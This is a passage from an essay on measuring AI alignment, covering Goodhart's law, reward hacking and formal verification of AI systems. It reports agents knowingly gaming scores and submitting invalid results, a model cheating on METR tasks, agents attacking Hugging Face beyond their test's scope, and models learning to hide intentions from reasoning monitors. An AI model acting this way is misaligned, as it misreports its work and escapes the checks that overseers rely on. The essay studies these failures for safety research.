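Each director's preferences are consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer early to on time, on time to late, and late to early. No reward function can represent these circular preferences, so a measure built on a reward function can't represent what this board wants. Leike mentions Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can have every property one would like, and replies that voting is still meaningful. The board can choose a tie-breaking rule beforehand so that the procedure always gives an answer, although a different rule would give a different answer.

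Applying the principles after the vote is a larger difficulty. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how to apply them in a particular case. When people judge a model's answers against stated principles, the principles conflict or favor no answer in a substantial portion of cases. In practice, the model settles those cases as it answers. Razeghi adds that many of these choices show up only in the answers a model gives in deployment, so an audit that scores a fixed collection of other answers can miss them. If the board adopts "treat suppliers fairly", the agent still decides many times a day what fairness requires, and the record of the vote doesn't help anyone score those decisions.

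Leike also considers having a capable, aligned AI system work out what an ideal process would have decided. This would take far less effort than running one, but he expects that most people would not regard the result as legitimate. A measure of how well a system follows a fair procedure therefore requires people to have actually carried out the procedure.

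## When a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure

To score the many decisions that a vote doesn't settle, the company might train a neural network to predict how its auditors would rate each payment, and use the predictions as a score. Suppose this score matches the auditors' ratings almost perfectly on last year's payments. The company then trains the agent to raise the score, opens an office abroad and upgrades to a cleverer model. A measure is *robust* if it keeps tracking what people care about through changes like these. There are four kinds of robustness:

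1. *Under optimisation*: a high score still indicates high value among options that a person or a training process chose for their high scores.
2. *Under new conditions*: the score still tracks value on inputs unlike the ones people used to check it.
3. *Under greater capability*: the score still tracks value when a more capable system earns it.
4. *When the system knows the measure*: the score still tracks value after the system has learned how the scoring works.

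A measure can have some of these properties and lack others. The company's score might work just as well abroad but become useless once the agent learns that auditors only look closely at payments above $10,000 and starts splitting large payments in two.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

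*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches options far outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but past some length the extra words no longer help.

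Answer length can also illustrate *causal* Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses the term *adversarial* Goodhart for cases where somebody tries to game the proxy. The agent that splits its payments is an example.

### The best of a thousand options

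A small calculation shows how much harm regressional Goodhart does. Suppose the company has 1,000 possible payment schedules, whose true values *V* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each schedule's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where the error *X* is independent of *V* and has the same distribution. The company picks the schedule with the highest score.

Variances of independent quantities add, so *U* has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, which puts the winning score at 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a score is real. When both means are zero, it is

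E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

The fraction here is one half, so on average the winner's true value is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 is error. A company that could see true values would have found a schedule worth 3.24.

This problem is fairly mild. With a million schedules to choose from, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4, so more optimisation still helps. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct for the error by halving the score.

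### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends heavily on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², for every *x* of at least 1. Half the errors are still below 1.42, but a few are very large, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 56. The schedule with the largest error now nearly always wins, so the winner's true value averages only about 0.08. If the company searches a million schedules, a thousand times as many, the average winning score rises to about 1,770, while the winner's average true value drops to about 0.003.

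Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Suppose that:

- *X* and *V* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean
- *X* is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it
- *V* has a much lighter tail than *X*, in the sense that *t*ᵖ · P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* > 1.

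Then, as *t* grows,

E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*].

In other words, options with extremely high scores are worth no more on average than options chosen at random. The expected true value instead grows without limit as scores rise if *V* is independent of *X*, with a finite mean and no upper limit, and the error's tail falls so fast that P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero, as it does for the bell curve.

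In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

Developers often try to limit the damage by keeping a trained model close to the model they started from. They measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically and grows as their probabilities diverge. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't work if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. In that case, for any reward level and any KL limit, a system that writes text and is rewarded for the finished text has some policy with an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below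 that limit.

A model can raise its average reward with little divergence by replacing very few of its answers with extremely high-scoring ones. Suppose rewards have the 1/*x*² tail, and the model changes 1% of its answers to ones that score above 1,000. The average reward rises by about 20, and the divergence is 0.08. If it instead changes one answer in 100,000 to one that scores above a million, the average again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015.

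Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, and found that their scores were broadly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring, but the good result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of true value, and they doubt that it is in practice. In their example, a score is exact for very good and very bad options, but has a bell-curve error with standard deviation 2 for options whose true value is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every true value. But a score of 6 requires either a true value of 6, which about one option in a billion reaches, or a mediocre option with an error of 5 to 7, which is far more common, so nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options.

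### Proxies that can't be hacked

A designer might hope to choose a proxy that is safe to optimise no matter how the optimisation proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea exact. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the average total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions, one true and one a proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies with

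*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Otherwise, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least when the robot must clean each room fully or not at all.

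However, this changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing else scores 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true measure. The proxy ranks the first policy higher even though the second is better, so the pair of measures is hackable after all.

Under the theorem, nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the system can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction. Then a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or at least one rates every policy the same. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy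 reward doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

With finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If the visit counts all lie on one line, any proxy that distinguishes the policies must rank them in one order or its reverse, so no simplified ranking is possible.

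The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A pair counts as hackable if any bad comparison exists, even one that would never come up in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy the developers started with. An increase in true reward that is smaller than the developers hoped for doesn't count as hacking under this definition.

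### A small average error can be very expensive

Developers usually check a learned score by its average error on data they already have. This error can be tiny even when optimising the score leads to disaster. Suppose an ordinary payment is worth 1 and a payment to a stranger is worth −100. The learned score is exact for ordinary payments but gives 2 to payments to strangers, which make up one in 100,000 of the past payments. The average error on the data is

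102/100,000 ≈ 0.001.

An agent that maximises the score will pay strangers every time, because 2 is more than 1, and will lose 101 per payment compared with the best policy.

The possible loss depends on how well the data covers the agent's options. If every option makes up at least a share *q* of the data and the average error is ε, the errors on any two options add up to at most ε/*q*. An agent choosing by the score therefore loses at most ε/*q* compared with the best choice. With *q* = 1/100,000 and ε = 0.00102, the limit is 102, which gives the company almost no protection. To make the limit useful, the company would need either far more data on rare actions or a way to stop the agent from taking them. If an action never appears in the data, *q* = 0 and the average error puts no limit on the loss.

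The agent in this example faces new conditions even though its environment is the same, because training has made a rare action common. Robustness under optimisation and robustness under new conditions are therefore hard to separate in practice.

### How far a learned score can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Asking people for enough ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true judge. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its ratings. The researchers then optimised against the small models and watched what happened to the large model's ratings. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, which produces *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the true reward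 followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β depend on things such as the size of the small model.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the score used for optimisation keeps rising. The other curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Researchers fitted the best-of-*n* curve on up to 1,000 answers and used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were known. Purely regressional errors like those in the thousand-schedule example can't produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. They also warned that their models were too weak to try adversarial strategies, which might break the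 pattern.

The experiment didn't give a clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If people have made *M* comparisons between answers, a fraction *p* of possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, and *K* limits the KL divergence, then the average gain is at most

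σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

For the best of 1,000, *K* is about 5.9, so the first term limits the gain to 3.44σ, close to the 3.24σ that the company would get by choosing its schedule with a perfect score. The second term implies that further optimisation stops being useful once *K* passes roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. It also implies that adding data alone improves results extremely slowly. If every answer is relevant, doubling the limit that 1,000 comparisons impose takes about 8 trillion comparisons.

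To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy alone don't settle the exact form. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way when developers optimize too far.

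### Working on the score instead of the task

Current agents can over-optimise a measure knowingly, whereas the small models of 2022 did so by accident. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on synthetic machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. The agents hacked the score in 57.1% of runs, and prompts about validity reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. They often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so a clearer explanation of the task might not have helped much.

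The evidence on whether greater capability makes this worse is mixed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks without a single exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero was made by further reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that training on rewards can encourage hacking, but it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different tests or inferring a general effect of scale. Still, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that a more capable model can exploit subtler gaps, even if a particular model does not.

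Cheating also makes capability itself hard to measure. METR (2026) ran into this in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

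| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour was the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by this rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may underestimate what it can do. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, and leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes some of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust.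 It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

The following month, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, by METR's reconstruction, the agents were trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing it.

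Keeping a measure secret is an obvious way to protect it, but this case shows why secrecy may not last. A system under pressure to score well has a reason to find out how the scoring works. A designer should probably assume that a capable system will succeed, and ask whether the measure would still be informative afterwards.

### Thresholds instead of maximisation

One remedy is to accept anything that scores above a modest threshold instead of looking for the highest score. With the heavy-tailed errors from before, a schedule picked at random from those scoring at least 3 has an average true value of about 0.84, ten times that of the highest scorer among 1,000. If the errors follow the bell curve, the same threshold does somewhat worse than picking the highest scorer, averaging 1.75 compared with 2.3.

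This advantage disappears when the threshold is high. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value falls to about 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and 0.02 at a threshold of 100, because passing depends increasingly on the error in a schedule's score. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about very high scores describes the same failure.

These figures also depend on the company choosing at random among the schedules that pass. An agent that has to reach the threshold using as few resources as possible is still optimising, and exploiting an error may be the easiest way to pass. Aligned-PAC's thresholds remove the reward for exceeding a requirement, but they don't prevent this kind of exploitation.

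### Measures kept in reserve

Another remedy is to check the winner with a second measure that wasn't used to choose it. In the bell-curve example, let the second score be *V* + *Y*, where *Y* is a fresh error independent of *X*. The winner, with a first score of 4.6, will average 2.3 on the second, which is its true value, because it wasn't selected for *Y*.

The check is less reliable if the two measures share errors. When *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, the second score averages about 3.4, which still overstates the winner's value by half. Two networks that learned from the same auditors could easily have correlated errors, since both will have learned the auditors' mistakes.

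The company could also use the second score to help choose a schedule. Picking the schedule with the highest average of the two independent scores would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.6, but the company would then have no unused score left to measure the gain.

Developers can also update a measure by collecting new ratings of what the trained system now does. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with new ratings, would add β*d* log *k* to the final true reward. Their estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the new ratings would not reduce the regressional part of the problem.

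A stricter rule is never to train on certain measures. Großmann cites evidence that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can encourage the model to hide its intentions. METR took OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's reasoning as a good sign. It also saw the detection of Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour as evidence that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies. But METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

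A measure that is never used in training still affects which model gets released if developers discard every model that fails it. Suppose a training method produces a model with hidden bad intentions 99 times out of 100, and an audit catches 95% of them and always passes good models. Of 100 models, about five bad ones and one good one will pass. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will therefore release a bad one about 83% of the time, even though the audit was never used in training. To prevent this, developers need to count the failures and treat a long run of them as evidence against the training method.

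### What a proof adds

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Mathematics is the best case because the measure and the goal can be the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this happens when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides whether the attempt succeeds. However strongly a model is optimised to pass that checker, any proof the checker accepts will be correct, though it may be unpleasant to read.

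The gate between the payments agent and the bank has some of this robustness. If the company has proved that the gate works, the payments rule holds under the proof's assumptions, however clever the agent is and even if it has read the gate's code.

But the proof doesn't stop the agent from misleading a manager, and training that rewards fast payment could encourage this. For example, the agent might learn to send requests late on Friday, when managers are tired. Since the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule, further training will favour whatever raises its score within the rule, including behaviour the company would have forbidden if it had thought of it.

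## What a proof about an AI system does and does not guarantee

A company may still want proof that an agent follows its payments rule, even if it knows the rule doesn't cover all bad behaviour. Provability is therefore another requirement for a measure of alignment, besides faithfulness and robustness. It must be possible to show that a real system, in use at a company, passes.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

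The best-known plan for proving that an AI system is safe is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It requires a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable and how much risk of unacceptable effects society will tolerate. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

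If every output has to pass the verifier before it has any effect, nobody needs to know how the AI came up with it.

Each component comes in grades. The specification grades run from 0 to 7, with the payments rule at 3. The world model has six:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
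| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The low levels are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated attacks that use the system's internal states. At level 6, the tests would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and at level 8 a formula gives how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

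The gate between the payments agent and the bank does well on this scale. Its code is short, so a proof about it might reach level 10. The claim that it never releases a payment without a matching approval record is arguably at level 5 for the world model, since it holds whatever the agent, the managers and the bank do. But the company wants to know whether money leaves its account without permission, which requires a model of how the bank behaves and who can write to the approval records. A claim that money never leaves without permission can't reach level 5, because in some possible world the bank gives the money away.

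### Adding up the remaining risk

Suppose the company has proved that, in the world its model describes, the agent breaks the specification this year with probability at most β. If something goes badly wrong anyway, there are only a few explanations. Either the agent broke the specification in a world that the model describes correctly, or the model was wrong, or the specification allowed something that it should have forbidden. So

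P(harm) ≤ β + P(world model wrong) + P(specification wrong).

The company's safety case allowed 0.1% for bad payments that get past the gate and 0.9% for forged approvals and break-ins. A proof about the gate reduces the 0.1% to zero. The 0.9% stays, because the world model used in the proof assumes that nobody forges an approval or goes round the gate. If there is also a 2% chance that the agent misleads a manager into approving something it shouldn't, which the specification permits, the proof reduces the total risk from 3.0% to 2.9%.

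The proof is more useful than that suggests. The original 0.1% held only if the agent behaved as well in real use as in the simulated bank. The proof removes that condition, which matters much more than a tenth of a percentage point to anyone who suspects that the agent can recognise a test.

For tasks with many steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least

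(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each payment, the chance that it is right about all of 10,000 payments is 99%. If the chance of error is one in 10,000, that falls to 37%. So even when the proof is perfect, a small flaw in the model can make its guarantee fail within a year.

The error rate ε is also hard to estimate. The company can use its records to estimate how often a clumsy agent runs into gaps in the model by accident, but a capable agent may search for gaps if finding them improves its score. The relevant ε is the error rate in situations that the agent itself brings about, which are the ones the company has the least data on.

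### An old objection

People argued about what proofs guarantee long before anyone wanted to prove things about AI. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, teach it, use it and find the mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for a proof that a large program is correct, because it would be extremely long and boring.

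Mechanical checking has answered much of the objection that people won't read long, tedious proofs carefully. But the objection still applies to specifications. No machine can check that a specification captures what people meant, so people have to read it, and few will read a 2,000-page specification carefully.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raises the more fundamental objection that a proof alone can never guarantee what a machine will do. The proof is about the program as an abstract object, but running the program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the axioms assume.

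Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made a similar point in 2013 in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. One of his examples is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The sender squares the message and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably decrypt the messages can also find the two primes, and nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer when *n* is large.

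Now suppose an attacker can get the owner to decrypt a message of the attacker's choosing. Take *n* = 77. The attacker squares 2 and sends 4. Four numbers below 77 leave a remainder of 4 when squared and divided by 77: 2, 9, 68 and 75. If the owner's machine replies with 9, the attacker subtracts 2 and gets 7, a factor of 77. The reply 68 also reveals a factor, and if the reply is 2 or 75, the attacker can try again with a new number. The attack uses the method in the proof, which showed that anyone who can decrypt messages can find the primes. Rabin's model did not include an attacker who could request decryptions.

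Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) challenges proposals like Guaranteed Safe AI. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most involve things such as human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in the detail a strong proof would require. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Dickson adds that a guarantee about a physical machine lasts only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the machine.

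Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics. They also note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the hardware. In the RowHammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring row. The verified code has no errors, but it relies on memory keeping the data stored in it.

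### What the defenders reply

Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can assign probabilities to several possibilities, or leave a question open, in which case the proof must cover every possible answer. The guarantee is then appropriately weaker where knowledge is poor.

Leaving behaviour unspecified is especially useful when a model includes people, because nobody can model them accurately. The company can assume that a manager might approve anything at any time, and prove that the agent still stays within its budget. But under that assumption it can't prove that the agent never pays a forged invoice, because the manager might approve one. In general, a model that allows more behaviour is safer to rely on, but fewer guarantees can be proved with it.

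The second reply is that an AI must predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan to take it over, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. I would put less weight on this argument than its proponents do, because the AI's model and the one used in a proof serve different purposes.

A safety proof needs a model that is right about every route to harm. An AI's plan can succeed with a less complete model, because that model only has to be right about the one plan.

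The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids assumptions. But testing is still worth doing alongside proof, because a proof covers only what is in the model, while a real-world test also includes effects nobody thought to write down, such as a memory chip that leaks charge.

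Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs. If events start to contradict the world model, a simpler backup takes over, because one can't just switch off the controller of a moving car. Developers can also limit each guarantee to a short period and verify the system again before the next. Monitoring helps more with errors that emerge gradually than with an error whose first visible sign is the disaster.

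*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes measuring the reliability of an agent's world model continuously and separately for each part of the world. In the paper's example, a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe. The model has hardly any data on the shortcut and doesn't account for the forklifts there. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark the route as uncertified, and the robot would stay out until it had learned more. The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. Delgrange notes that the established methods for certifying each change to a robot's behaviour require extensive data and don't scale to general environments.

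Fetzer and Dickson are right that no proof establishes by itself that a physical system is safe, but proofs relative to a model can still be useful. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, even though that theory also described idealised beams. The comparison is limited because nothing in a bridge's environment searches for loads that the engineers left out. A capable AI under pressure to score well may be more like Rabin's attacker.

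### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

A company may have several world models and not be sure which is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what one can still guarantee in that case. They start with a list of theories about the world, give each a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule as data comes in.

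A simple version of the argument goes like this. Let *w*₀ be the weight that the true theory has at the start and *wₜ* its weight after *t* observations. If the true theory really does generate the data, the average of 1/*wₜ* never increases. A positive quantity whose average never increases is unlikely to become very large, and the exact statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*wₜ* ≥ δ*w*₀ at every time *t*.

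The true theory's weight may be low for a while, but it will probably never fall below a very low floor. A cautious guardrail can use the highest prediction of harm from any theory above that floor, and block the action if that prediction is too high. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those above the floor, so the real chance of harm is no higher than the guardrail's figure. The observations don't have to be independent, which is useful for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

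Suppose every theory on the company's list starts with a weight of at least 10% and δ is 1%, so the floor is 0.1%. A supplier emails to say it has a new bank account. The theory that the message is genuine has a weight of 97%, and the theory that a thief has taken over the supplier's email has 3%. Averaging over both gives about a 3% chance of losing the money. The guardrail instead uses the thief theory, which predicts a near-certain loss, and blocks the payment until something like a phone call to the supplier lowers that theory's weight below 0.1%.

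That is sensible for one odd message. But the true theory has to be on the list, and a list long enough to make this likely gives each theory a smaller initial weight, which lowers the floor. Some theory above the floor will then predict a disaster for almost anything the agent could do, so the safe agent does nothing. Calculating the weights exactly is also infeasible for rich sets of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large neural networks could approximate them, more accurately as computing power increases, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in that approximation.

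### Proving something about a trained network

The gate works because the payments rule doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, but some rules do. A guarantee that the company's agent flags suspicious invoices, for example, requires a proof about the network that does the flagging.

The simplest method replaces each input with a range. Take a network of one neuron with two inputs, both between 0 and 1: *x*₁ measures how unusual the price is and *x*₂ how well the company knows the supplier. The neuron computes

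score = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1),

and the company flags any invoice that scores above 0.5. One invoice has *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, so it scores 0.9. Would the company still flag it if both measurements were off by up to 0.1?

- *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so 2*x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so −*x*₂ lies between −0.3 and −0.1.
- Adding these and the 0.1 gives a score between 0.6 and 1.2.

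The lowest possible score is above 0.5, so the answer is yes. A few additions are enough to prove this for infinitely many invoices, which no amount of testing could do.

With more neurons the ranges become too wide. Consider a network whose output is

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

This is the absolute difference between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. But the interval method gives an upper limit of 2, because each neuron can reach 1 on its own and the method doesn't account for the fact that they can't both be active at once.

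Better methods keep track of the inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

output ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel and the limit is exact. When even these linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits a neuron's behavior into "active" and "inactive" cases that are each easier to bound. Splitting 300 neurons this way can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out nearly all of them early, but verification is known to be hard in the worst case.

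### What the best verifiers can do

The annual competition for these tools is a good guide to the state of the art. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound search, and runs on graphics processors.

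That is an impressive score, so it matters what the problems were. These are some of them, as Ladner and colleagues and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe them:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values don't change the label |
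| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every value by at most 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice it gives |
| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence within set limits doesn't change its class |
| A controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone remains stable |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition and was used in 18 problems. GPT-3 is more than 1,200 times larger. The transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have two or three layers and classify about 60% of small images correctly.

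The gap is in coverage as well as size. Most of the image properties are local, meaning that each proof covers only one photograph and images almost identical to it. A company that proved such a property for every invoice it received last year would have no guarantee about next year's invoices, unless they were almost identical to last year's.

The safeNLP problems come closest to language models. One of the two networks is meant to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced the numbers, and a user may phrase the question in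 a way that lands outside the box.

The drone example has a similar gap in its model of the physical world. To keep the problem tractable, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore shows only that the controller can fly this approximation of the drone. A sister competition specialises in systems of this kind, where the network's outputs affect its later inputs. Sasaki (2026) describes it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which focuses on networks in isolation.

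Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and the label was proved robust for 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

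### When the verifier is wrong

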